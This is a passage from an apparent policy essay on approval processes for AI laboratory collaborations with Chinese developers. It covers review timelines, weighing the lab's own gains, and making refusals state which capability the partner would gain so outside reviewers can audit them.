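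Slow reviews can also discourage people from proposing collaborations. A laboratory can reduce this problem by promising an answer within two weeks and listing activities that need no approval, such as discussing published papers or contributing to open-source verification tools.

The calculation also ignores what the laboratory itself might learn. Chinese developers may have more to teach about efficiency than American ones, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computing power. The approver should therefore estimate the laboratory's own speed-up with the same formula. That speed-up will often be small, because Moonshot releases its weights and American engineers can study them without a joint project.

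Companies also have a commercial reason to describe any trade secret as a danger to national security. To guard against this, the approver should have to state in any refusal which capability the partner would gain and how much sooner. The outside reviewers whom laboratories already use for safety could then read a sample of the refusals and ask about any that leave this out.
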